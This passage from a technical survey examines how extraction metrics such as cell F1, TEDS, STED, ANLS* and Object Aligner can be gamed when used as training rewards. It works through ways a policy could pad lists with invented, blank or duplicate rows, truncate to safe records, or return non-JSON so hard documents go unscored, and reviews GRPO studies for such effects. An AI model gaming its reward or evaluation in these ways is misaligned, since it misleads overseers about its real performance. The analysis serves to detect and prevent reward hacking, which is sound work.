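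A policy can raise its cell F1 by padding a list with mostly invented rows. Suppose a register has 1,000 rows of ten fields, and two of the fields, such as state and currency, are the same in every row. A model that returns only 50 rows, all correct, gets a cell F1 of 0.095. If it adds 950 rows with the right state and currency but invented values in the other eight fields, its F1 rises to 0.24. The models in ExtractBench left rows out instead of inventing them, but nobody had trained them on this score.

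A fixed penalty avoids the falling threshold. If a scorer adds 1 for each match and subtracts c points for each surplus record, a guess with probability q of matching raises the expected score only if q > c / (1 + c), whatever the current score. The threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 33% for c = 0.5. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose c and that scores can become negative.

### Four invented lines

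Prediction (g) contains the four real invoice lines followed by four invented ones. The unpadded list already scored perfectly, so padding can't raise any score, but the size of the drop shows how strongly each scheme discourages it.

| | Score of (g) |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 |
| Value accuracy by path | 1.00 |
| Object Aligner, told to ignore surplus records | 1.00 |
| STED, if surplus records cost only the length term | 0.95 |
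| Cell F1, whole-record F1 and Stickler F1 | 0.667 |
| TEDS, 31-node tree | 0.525 |
| TEDS, 17-node tree | 0.515 |
| Object Aligner with default penalties, and ANLS* | 0.50 |
| STED, if each surplus record also costs 1 | 0.45 |
| Donut's formula, unit costs | 0.06 |

Value accuracy by path is 1.00 only because the invented lines come last. If they came first, they would push every real line down four places and the score would be 0. A policy trained on this score would therefore learn to pad at the end.

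The gate that Singh and colleagues put on value accuracy closes this gap on text documents. The path F1 of (g) is 0.667, below their limit of 0.95, so the gated score is 0. But the limit still allows some padding. On an invoice with 20 lines, two invented lines at the end give a path F1 of 0.952 and don't lower the gated score, while a third reduces it to 0.

STED has two figures because the formula by Wang and colleagues can be read in two ways, and the documentation for their released code doesn't settle which is correct. If each surplus record adds only the length term of 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.4/8, or 0.95, which is also the result with the default in mokhld's implementation. On that reading, surplus records can't bring a complete list's score below 0.90, because the penalty is 0.1 times their share of the list.

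### Generic rows that fill a gap

The thresholds above apply when a wrong guess becomes a surplus record. With partial credit it often doesn't, because if the list is still missing a record, the guess can be matched to that record and given points for a slight resemblance.

Prediction (b), which omits the bolts, scores 0.75 in Object Aligner. Suppose the model adds the line (Part, 1, 5.00), in which no value is right. With the list marked as unordered and the library's default comparisons, the line still resembles (Bolt, 10, 4.00):

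- "Part" and "Bolt" have one letter in common, the final t, and score 0.5 under Jaro similarity, which counts shared letters in nearby positions
- the quantities 1 and 10 score 0.1
- the amounts 5.00 and 4.00 score 0.5

The average is 0.37. Since the new pair takes the missing record's place in the denominator, the list score rises to 3.37/4, or 0.84.

If the invoice had only those three lines, adding the same generic line would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.75. Adding it therefore raises the expected score only if the model's estimated probability that a line is missing is at least 73%. That much confidence is hard to justify for a short invoice, but when a model stops after 100 of 500 records, the input may well make it clear that the list continues. Stopping there gives a score of 0.20, while adding 400 generic rows with an average similarity of 0.3 raises it to 0.44.

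ANLS*, the measure by Peer and colleagues, pairs as many records as it can, so adding rows up to the length of the reference doesn't lower the score, even if they have nothing in common with the missing records. TEDS raises the score for such a row, because relabeling three values takes fewer edits than deleting a whole record. Cell F1 penalizes wrong cells, so its score depends on how many values match. If the added line shares one of three values with the bolts, the score of (b) falls from 0.857 to 0.833, and if it shares two, the score rises to 0.917.

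One fix is to set a minimum similarity for each field. Object Aligner has a setting for this, `threshold`, but its default is 0. At 0.8, all three resemblances above would count as 0, the generic line would become surplus, and the score would fall to 0.60. But near misses would lose their credit too. An amount of 4.40 instead of 4.00 has a similarity of 0.71, so it would count as 0.

Another fix is to reject weak pairs entirely, as Stickler does with its default threshold of 0.7. This removes the reward for generic rows but adds little penalty for them. AWS Labs notes that when the lists are the same length, every record gets a partner, and a rejected pair lowers precision but not recall.

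Suppose a model finds six of ten records and stops. Stickler gives it a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. If the model adds four junk records, precision falls to 0.60, recall rises to 1.00 and F1 stays at 0.75. A team that watched only recall would think the model had stopped truncating its lists. Stickler has an option to count rejected pairs in the denominator of recall, which keeps recall at 0.60 and lowers F1 to 0.60.

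The strictest threshold, a perfect match, gives no credit to generic rows, but it also gives none to a record with 19 of 20 values right. A policy early in training may then produce hardly any records that score, and so have little to learn from.

### Blank rows

A scorer that gives credit for correct nulls can also reward rows with no content. Suppose each record has ten fields, six of which are usually blank. An all-null row matches 60% of the cells in a record the extraction missed. The match rate needed for an added row to raise F1 is never above 50%, so adding an all-null row raises F1 whenever a record is missing.

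If a model finds six of ten such records, its cell F1 under the rules of Zhang and colleagues is 0.75. Adding four blank rows raises it to 0.84. The same rows raise Object Aligner's score from 0.60 to 0.84, because Object Aligner counts two empty values as a perfect match.

A scorer can close this gap by ignoring fields that are blank on both sides, as ANLS* does inside a record. A blank row then adds nothing to the score, while an invented value in a blank field still counts as an error. However, scores become less stable on sparse documents. If a form has only two values filled in, one invented value lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.67. Deleting blank rows before scoring is simpler, but a policy can avoid the deletion by filling in a single field in the row.

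Galtea, a testing platform, has an optional rule for comparing numbers that passes a field if neither side contains a number it can parse. The rule can't parse "1,250" because of the comma, so if the correct amount is null, an invented "1,250" passes. Writing a plain null in the reference instead of a rule prevents this, but then an empty string also fails.

### Settings that ignore extra data

Some scorers let a developer switch off the penalty for surplus records, as with the `ignoreExcess` setting in Object Aligner. This makes sense when the reference is known to be incomplete, since a correct record that the annotator missed should not lower the score. But it turns the list score into a kind of recall.

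Drchal's main example, an organization chart, shows how easy this is to exploit. The chart has six people and three mentorships, and the schema sets `ignoreExcess` on the list of mentorships. Six people form 30 possible mentor-mentee pairs, so a model that listed all 30 would get full marks for that list without reading who mentors whom.

A small penalty for each surplus record would be safer than none. If the reference is missing about a tenth of the true records, the penalty slightly lowers the score of every unpadded prediction, but by a similar amount for every good system. Annotators can also check a sample of the surplus records to see how many are real, which takes labor but shows whether the setting is needed.

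Galtea's JSON Field Match compares only the top level of the JSON and never lowers the score for an extra field there. It treats the whole `items` list as one value, so the four invented lines in (g) would make that value wrong and give a score of 0. But if the top level itself holds the records, for example with one field per product, a policy can add extra products without lowering its score. Galtea offers a strict version that counts unexpected fields against the score, but it also penalizes harmless additions, such as optional metadata.

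A policy can also pad a single value. Galtea's rule for text patterns passes if the pattern occurs anywhere in the value, so a string that lists a hundred candidate invoice numbers would pass if one of them matches. Galtea advises anchoring the pattern when the whole value has to match, but an anchored pattern also rejects values with a harmless prefix, such as "No. 4711".

### Duplicates and alternative readings

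Under one-to-one matching, an exact copy of a correct record goes unmatched because its reference record is already matched to the original. Copies can raise the score when several predicted records can match the same reference record. For example, *Theme Similarity Metrics*, which documents ways to compare two lists of themes, defines precision as the share of predicted themes that resemble any reference theme.

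Suppose there are ten reference themes and a model predicts ten, five of which match. Precision and recall are both 0.50. If the model adds 40 copies of one correct theme, 45 of its 50 themes have a match. Precision rises to 0.90, recall stays at 0.50, and F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

One-to-one matching, which the same documentation describes as an alternative, removes the gain from repeated entries but penalizes split entries more harshly. Deleting duplicates before scoring keeps the looser matching, but it would also delete a real second purchase of bolts and would miss near copies with one changed letter.

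One-to-one matching still leaves room for a subtler form of padding, in which a policy returns several readings of the same doubtful record. Suppose a model reads nine of ten invoice lines correctly, but can't tell whether the last price is 4.00 or 4.90 and gives each reading an even chance. It can return one reading or both:

| | One reading | Both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Expected whole-record F1 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
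| Expected cell F1 | 0.983 | 0.952 |

Whole-record F1 slightly favors returning both versions of a line, even though one is certainly wrong and the lines no longer add up to the invoice total. Cell F1 penalizes the second version because at most one of its three values can add a match. Whole-record credit therefore discourages generic rows but rewards listing alternative versions of the same record. A rule that gives no credit to a record when the list also contains a close variant would remove that reward, but it could deny credit for correct records when an invoice really does list two similar purchases.

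### Scores that stop at zero

Donut's formula sets negative scores to zero, and Teklia's *Implement the Tree Edit Distance metric*, a software proposal, quotes the same clipped version. With unit costs, four invented lines lower the invoice's score to 0.06, and a fifth lowers it to 0. A prediction with 5,000 invented lines therefore scores the same as one with five.

This removes the incentive to stop, though it doesn't reward padding. A model that repeats a line until it runs out of space loses no more than one that made a few bad guesses. If all the outputs compared for a document during training score 0, the shorter ones gain no advantage.

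Without the floor, five invented lines would score −0.18, but 5,000 would score about −1,175, and one such output could dominate the average of a whole batch. The denominator in TEDS avoids both problems because the score approaches 0 without reaching it. On the 17-node tree, five invented lines score 0.46 and 5,000 score 0.0008. However, TEDS penalizes moderate padding less, as the 0.515 for (g) shows. A lower floor, such as −1, is a compromise that keeps the strong penalty for the first few invented lines.

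### One name instead of a list

An exception in ANLS* can reward an incomplete answer. Older question-answering datasets store several acceptable answers as a list, and any one of them deserves full marks. To stay compatible with these datasets, Peer and colleagues treat a reference list as a set of alternatives when the prediction is a single string, so one correct item can get full marks even when the task calls for the whole list.

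If the reference lists two participants, Alice and Bob, the prediction `["Alice"]` scores 0.5, but the bare string `"Alice"` scores 1. The bare string would still score 1 if the reference listed 100 participants, including Alice. This exception doesn't raise scores on invoice lines, because a string can't match a record with several fields.

A scorer can fix this by validating the prediction first and giving it 0 if the model returned a string where the schema requires an array. Systems that force the output to fit the schema already prevent this mismatch. Scoring the older datasets as well would require converting their answer lists to ANLS*'s separate type for alternatives.

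### Short lists of safe records

Deleting a record raises the expected score if the record's chance of being right is below the break-even threshold. Under precision, the threshold is the current precision, so the best list is often very short. Suppose a model is 99% sure of one invoice line and 90% sure of each of the other nine. The full list has an expected precision of 0.909. Returning only the surest line raises expected precision to 0.99.

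A beta of 0.5 causes a milder form of the same problem. At a score of 0.90, dropping any record with less than a 72% chance of being right raises the expected score. Under F1, the threshold would be 45%.

Whole-record credit shortens lists most when the records are long. If a record has 20 fields and the model reads each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole record has only a 36% chance of being right. In a list with a whole-record F1 of 0.80, the break-even probability is 40%, so the policy gains by dropping the record. Under cell F1, the policy would keep the record, because 95% of its cells are right on average.

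STED can reward a policy for shortening its lists, even to nothing, if the length term is the only penalty for unmatched records. The formula as printed gives an empty list a score of 0.90 against a reference of ten invoice lines. Ten lines with one wrong price each would score 0.83, so a policy that often misreads prices would score higher by returning an empty list.

Raising the weight of the length term from 0.1 to 1, which mokhld's implementation allows, would lower the empty list's score to 0. But it would again reward generic rows. If structure and content have equal weight, the penalty for a row with the right field names and three wrong values is 0.5, while the penalty for a missing row would be 1.

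Object Aligner's `ignoreMissing` setting, the counterpart of `ignoreExcess`, leaves missing records out of the denominator, so a single correct line from a ten-line invoice scores 1. This suits an application that needs only a few reliable examples. For other applications, a developer should penalize missing records or require a minimum recall. A fixed minimum is crude, though, because when a model can't reach it on a hard document, improvements below it don't raise the score.

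A system can raise its average by returning no usable answer on hard documents if the scorer skips them. Galtea, for example, skips the evaluation if the output isn't a JSON object, so that document gets no score. Suppose a system scores 0.90 on eight documents and 0.30 on two hard ones, for an average of 0.78. If it replied to the two hard documents in plain text, the average over the scored documents would be 0.90. Counting such outputs as 0 removes the incentive, but it can also lower the average because of network faults, as when Peer and colleagues give a request 0 after five failed retries. The number of failures should therefore be reported beside the score.

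### A padding test

Anyone with a scorer and a few dozen predictions can look for these openings before training starts. The test is to append k extra records to each prediction, score it again, and plot the average score against k. Three kinds of record cover most of the cases above:

- junk, whose values occur nowhere in the reference
- duplicates of records already in the prediction
- plausible records, with common values such as a quantity of 1 or the usual currency, and invented values elsewhere

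A test of padding must start from incomplete predictions, because adding duplicates to an incomplete list may raise its score. Drchal's experiment added one to three duplicates to perfect lists, where the score could only fall.

The table below shows the results for an invoice with ten lines of three fields each. The model returned the first six lines correctly and then stopped. Each plausible record added as padding has the right quantity for one of the four missing lines and two wrong values. The fifth to eighth plausible records repeat the quantities of the first four. A value counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

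| | No extra records | 4 junk | 8 junk | 4 plausible | 8 plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cell F1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Object Aligner | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| ANLS* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Stickler F1, threshold 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| TEDS, unit costs | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

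Only cell F1 falls in every column. Object Aligner falls more steeply with junk but rises with plausible records until the list is as long as the reference, and TEDS rises with both. ANLS* and Stickler stay flat for the first four junk records, which bring the list up to the reference's length. If the ten lines have no values in common, duplicates score the same as junk in all six rows. Duplicates need a separate curve where lines share values or matching isn't one-to-one.

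Testing only one large k could miss the problem. TEDS is lower with eight junk records than with none, but it is highest with four, when the padded list is as long as the reference. The test should therefore include small values of k and some close to the number of missing records.

Cell F1 passes here because each plausible record has a third of its cells right, just under the break-even of 37.5%. If two of every three values were right, adding four records would raise F1 to 0.87. For a prediction with only two of the ten lines, F1 is 0.33 and the break-even is 17%, so even records with one right value in three would raise the score. The test should therefore use poor predictions as well as good ones.

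Running the padding test in reverse shows whether the scoring rewards short lists. The program removes the k records that the model is least sure of, or just the last k, and scores the rest. It should also try an empty list, a list of blank rows and an output that isn't JSON. All the curves need replotting after any fix to the scoring, because a fix that stops rewarding padding can start rewarding short lists.

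## What happened when such scores were used as training rewards

Several research groups have used scores like these to train models or search for better prompts. None of the results below shows a policy that learned to pad its lists, but they don't rule it out, because most of the studies report a single combined score, which can stay almost the same while lists grow or shrink.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

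Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates several outputs for the same document and a program scores each one. Training then makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, give the formula for this relative reward, called the advantage:

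- advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a policy writes eight outputs for an invoice. Seven score 0.60, and the eighth, which has an extra guessed line, scores 0.61. The eighth output's advantage is about 2.6, and the others' are about −0.4. If the eighth had scored 0.90, its advantage would have been the same, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap between the scores.

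In practice, the other seven outputs differ from each other too. If their scores vary by 0.10, a bonus of 0.01 for padding has little effect within one group. But the bonus favors padding in every group, so its effect can add up over thousands of documents. GRPO usually also penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which slows this drift.

### Recall as the reward

In *MedRepBench*, Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images, to list the test items on photographed Chinese laboratory reports. Each item has a name, a value, a unit, a reference range and a flag for abnormal results. The scoring program pairs items whose names match after normalization, then calculates recall for each of the five fields. The reward is the average of the five recalls. This kind of reward leaves the most room for padding, because the published formula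 does not penalize surplus items.

After GRPO training on 800 reports, average recall rose from 73.31% to 79.45%. When the model also received the report's text, recall rose from 82.37% to 87.41%. Shang and colleagues describe the 800 reports as additional data but say they computed the reward against the benchmark's released labels, so it is unclear whether the training and test reports overlap.

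They report neither precision nor list length. Their test does limit padding, because it cuts each output to the number of items in the reference before calculating recall. They argue that invented items therefore take up places that correct ones could have had, but this is true only of invented items that come early in the list. If a report has 20 items and the model returns all 20 followed by 20 invented ones, the program discards the second half and recall is 100%. The 6-point gain therefore reflects more correct fields in the part of the list that the program kept, and the test doesn't measure the rest. They don't mention a cut when they describe the training reward.

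The fields also make guessing easy. A model could add a common test such as hemoglobin, fill in its usual unit and range, and mark the result as normal. If the report contains that test with a normal result, four of the five fields can match even though the model invented the value.

One result is weak evidence against widespread invention of test items. A language model judged the trained model's explanations for patients and was instructed to count nonexistent test items as errors. The share of acceptable explanations rose from 56.27% to 60.64%. But the judge did not check the JSON lists, which could still have contained surplus items.

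### Rewards that count surplus items

Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on synthetic extraction tasks built from research papers, encyclopedia articles and regulatory documents. The reward averages the similarity of all expected fields, and falls to 0 if the output isn't valid JSON or lacks a required field. For a list, the program turns each item into an embedding and finds the best one-to-one pairing among items with a similarity above 0.35. It then calculates:

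- list similarity = 2 × summed similarity of the pairs / (predicted items + reference items)

This is F1 with partial credit, so a surplus item lowers the score. But the match threshold is low enough that generic items can raise it. By the break-even rule for F1, an added item raises the score if its similarity to an unpaired reference item is more than half the current list score. When the list score is below 0.70, any new pair that passes the 0.35 threshold therefore raises it. For example, if a model returns six of ten items with an average similarity of 0.9, the list scores 0.675. Adding a vague item with a similarity of 0.4 to one of the missing four raises the score to 0.682.

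On 1,000 held-out tasks, the average reward was 0.507 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.573 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 scored 0.457. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from an increase in the share of valid JSON, from 79.9% to 89.0%. Invalid outputs score 0, so these figures imply that the average among valid outputs rose only from about 0.635 to 0.644. The test score was also the training reward, so these results can't establish whether the policy had exploited a weakness in that reward.

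Godoy's training setup also discouraged long lists by limiting outputs to 532 tokens during reinforcement learning. A list that reaches this limit is usually cut off before its closing bracket, which makes the JSON invalid and the reward 0. This should discourage padding, but it could also teach a policy to stop early on documents that do contain long lists. The comparison of training stages reports only the reward and the share of valid JSON, so it would not show either effect.

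Godoy calls the method GRPO, but describes estimating advantages with a learned prediction of future reward instead of the group's average. The example with eight invoice outputs may therefore not apply to this training run.

Li and colleagues used a more conventional F1 score as part of their reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to extract entities, such as methods and datasets, and the relations between them from scientific papers. Their method, R²GRPO, adds up four terms:

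- F1 on the extracted entities or relations
- the word overlap between matched entities and their references
- a score for citing text that really occurs in the source, with a penalty for long citations
- a score for reasoning that follows certain patterns, such as explaining why a phrase implies a relation

Only the F1 term penalizes surplus records. The overlap term averages over matched entities and ignores the rest, while the last two terms concern the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The penalty for long citations directly discourages padding in quoted evidence, but not in the list of records.

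| | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | Relation F1 on a second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.24 | 7.09 | 4.20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.76 | 42.22 | 19.45 |
| GRPO with F1 alone | 76.18 | 48.84 | 42.34 |
| R²GRPO | 77.55 | 54.59 | 45.72 |
| Fine-tuning on templated reasoning, then R²GRPO | 84.36 | 66.81 | 55.08 |

The second test set contains papers unlike those used in training. GRPO with F1 alone did much better on this set than ordinary fine-tuning, so a plain F1 reward can teach a model to extract sets of records. Adding the other three reward terms improved every result further. Those terms also changed what the model wrote before its answer, so the improvement doesn't show that F1 scored the lists badly.

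Li and colleagues report that responses first grew longer during training and then shorter. Response length includes the reasoning, so it can't show whether the number of records changed. F1 could also have stayed the same if the policy moved from missing relations to inventing them.

### A reward that tolerates both long and short lists

Sun and colleagues, whose model extracts opinions from product reviews, used a reward with five parts. After pairing the records by optimal assignment, the program adds up:

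- 0.20 × summed similarity of the pairs / number of reference records
- 0.30 × share of pairs in which both target and aspect are right
- 0.25 × share of predicted records whose target is grounded, meaning that it either occurs in the review or is simply the product
- 0.20 × average probability that a larger teacher model gives to the predicted aspects
- 0.05 × a score for valid format

Once the list is as long as the reference, adding records with grounded targets doesn't lower any of these terms, and it can raise the third by reducing the share of invented targets. Because the second term divides by the number of pairs, a policy can instead raise that term by returning only its highest-confidence records.

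The next table shows both effects for a review with six reference records, which is about the average in the main dataset. All targets are grounded and distinct, and the errors affect only the aspects. The reward column leaves out the teacher and format terms.

| Prediction | Reward | F1 on target, aspect and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Six records, three with the wrong aspect | 0.567 | 0.50 |
| The same six, plus six copies of a correct one | 0.567 | 0.33 |
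| One correct record | 0.583 | 0.29 |

The single record gets the highest reward although it has the lowest F1. For reviews that mention parts of a product, Sun and colleagues give more weight to the second and third terms, which widens the single record's lead to 0.675 against 0.600.

They anticipated one such shortcut. An empty list contains no invented targets, so it could have earned full marks on the third term. To prevent this, they set that term to 0 for empty lists. A list with one record still gets full marks. They describe the empty-list rule as a precaution and don't report that any policy had returned empty lists.

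The measured results don't suggest that either weakness dominated. Qwen3-4B reached an F1 of 0.747 with the full reward, compared with 0.716 after training on its own outputs without these rewards. Removing the term for grounded targets lowered F1 to 0.737. Since F1 penalizes surplus records, adding enough useless records to double the length of every list would have cut it by about a third. Sun and colleagues also tracked the second and third terms during training and found that the corresponding validation measures improved along with them. They caution that this doesn't formally rule out shortcuts.

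The training method may have helped. Unlike GRPO, it uses only one output per review in each step, and the reward determines how strongly that output moves the student toward the probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. If the teacher would rarely repeat a record six times, a high reward for doing so encourages the student less than it would under GRPO. Sun and colleagues also removed identical records from the teacher's labels before training, so the student had fewer examples of repetition to copy.

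### Searching for prompts with Object Aligner

Drchal also used GEPA, the prompt optimizer from the ordering experiments, on graph extraction, where the output lists entities and the links between them. One version of the reward mapped predicted identifiers to reference identifiers, and the other compared them literally.

The four graph datasets were generated descriptions of organizations, computer science abstracts, biomedical abstracts, and biomedical sentences with graphs of their meaning. For each setting, Drchal ran the search ten times, with a budget of 800 scored outputs on the generated data and 600 on the rest. The test always used the version that maps identifiers. Drchal found that Object Aligner helped or made no difference on every dataset, including those for the ordering tasks.

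How much the mapping can help depends on where the identifiers come from. In the computer science data, Drchal numbered the entities in order of first appearance, so a prompt could describe that convention and the model could score well even under the literal reward. The biomedical abstracts use database codes that a reader can't work out from the text. No prompt can reliably get the model to produce them, so the literal reward gives GEPA almost no information about whether the links are right.

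The GEPA optimizer can also receive a list of corrections that explicitly identifies surplus items and gives the amount of score each correction would recover. For a damaged organization chart that scored 0.77, removing a surplus agenda item would recover 0.062, and adding a missing employee would recover 0.042.

Prompt search can still reward over-extraction. GEPA keeps prompts that score best on individual documents, so an instruction to list every plausible relation could survive because it scores best on a few documents with many relations. But a developer can read the final prompt and delete that instruction, which isn't possible with a tendency that GRPO has trained into the model's weights.

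### Tree scores that select the training data

A score can influence training without being the reward. *MinerU2.5-Pro* describes a document transcription model whose training ends with a GRPO stage. Before training, its developers used TEDS to decide which tables to include and how to label them. They had the earlier MinerU2.5 and two outside models transcribe each table, then measured how closely each pair of transcriptions agreed. If the two outside models agreed with each other but not with MinerU2.5, their shared answer became the label. If all three disagreed, the table went to further correction or to human experts.

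With the new data and training, the model's score on OmniDocBench rose from 92.98 to 95.69 with no change in architecture. Using TEDS to select tables accounts for only part of that gain.

Agreement between models is a weak test for missing rows in long tables. If a transcription omits one row from a table of 100 rows and five columns, its TEDS is still about 0.99. Two models that both skip the row agree perfectly, and their shared mistake can become a training label. *MinerU2.5-Pro* reports that all the systems its developers examined shared certain errors.

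It also reports that OmniDocBench version 1.5 matched page elements in a way that favored particular output formats. If a team used the same matching in a reward, GRPO would reinforce sampled outputs that divided the page like the reference, even if every output contained the same text.

### Did the lists get longer?

The rewards differ in how they treat surplus records, but most of the published results have the same gap:

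| | Effect of a surplus record on the reward | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | None in the formula | Recall after cutting the list |
| Godoy | Lowers it | Average reward, valid JSON |
| Li and colleagues | Lowers the F1 term | F1 |
| Sun and colleagues | None beyond the reference length, if its target is grounded | F1, share of invented targets |
| Drchal | Lowers it by default | Object Aligner score, plus each dataset's usual metric if it has one |

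None of these rewards separately penalizes duplicates. The closest thing to a count penalty is the paragraph-count term in the Infinity-Parser reward for page transcription.

Precision and recall together would show whether the lists had grown. If a study pools the counts from all documents, recall divided by precision equals the number of predicted records divided by the number of reference records. Wang, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *PlanE*, publish both figures for Qwen3-8B, which they trained to extract medical relations from Chinese text:

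| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Predicted / reference records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.76 | 51.41 | 51.09 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 49.95 | 50.36 | 50.15 | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuning with subtasks | 51.34 | 51.25 | 51.29 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning with subtasks, then GRPO | 52.34 | 51.99 | 52.17 | 0.99 |

In the second pair of rows, the model was also trained on smaller tasks, such as finding the entities without naming their relation. GRPO left the average list length almost unchanged in both pairs. Padding the lists would normally have raised recall and lowered precision, but here the two moved in the same direction. Wang and colleagues describe the reward only as a combination of format and value scores, so it is unclear whether surplus records lowered the reward. They also set aside some examples for reinforcement learning, which left the GRPO versions with fewer for fine-tuning.

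Another of their experiments shows that F1 can stay almost the same when list length changes. The model trained with subtasks extracted relations in two ways, once starting from the entities and once from the relation types. Keeping every record found either way made the lists 28% longer than the reference, with 45.49% precision and 58.10% recall. F1 was 51.03, only 0.26 points below the score for extracting the relations directly.
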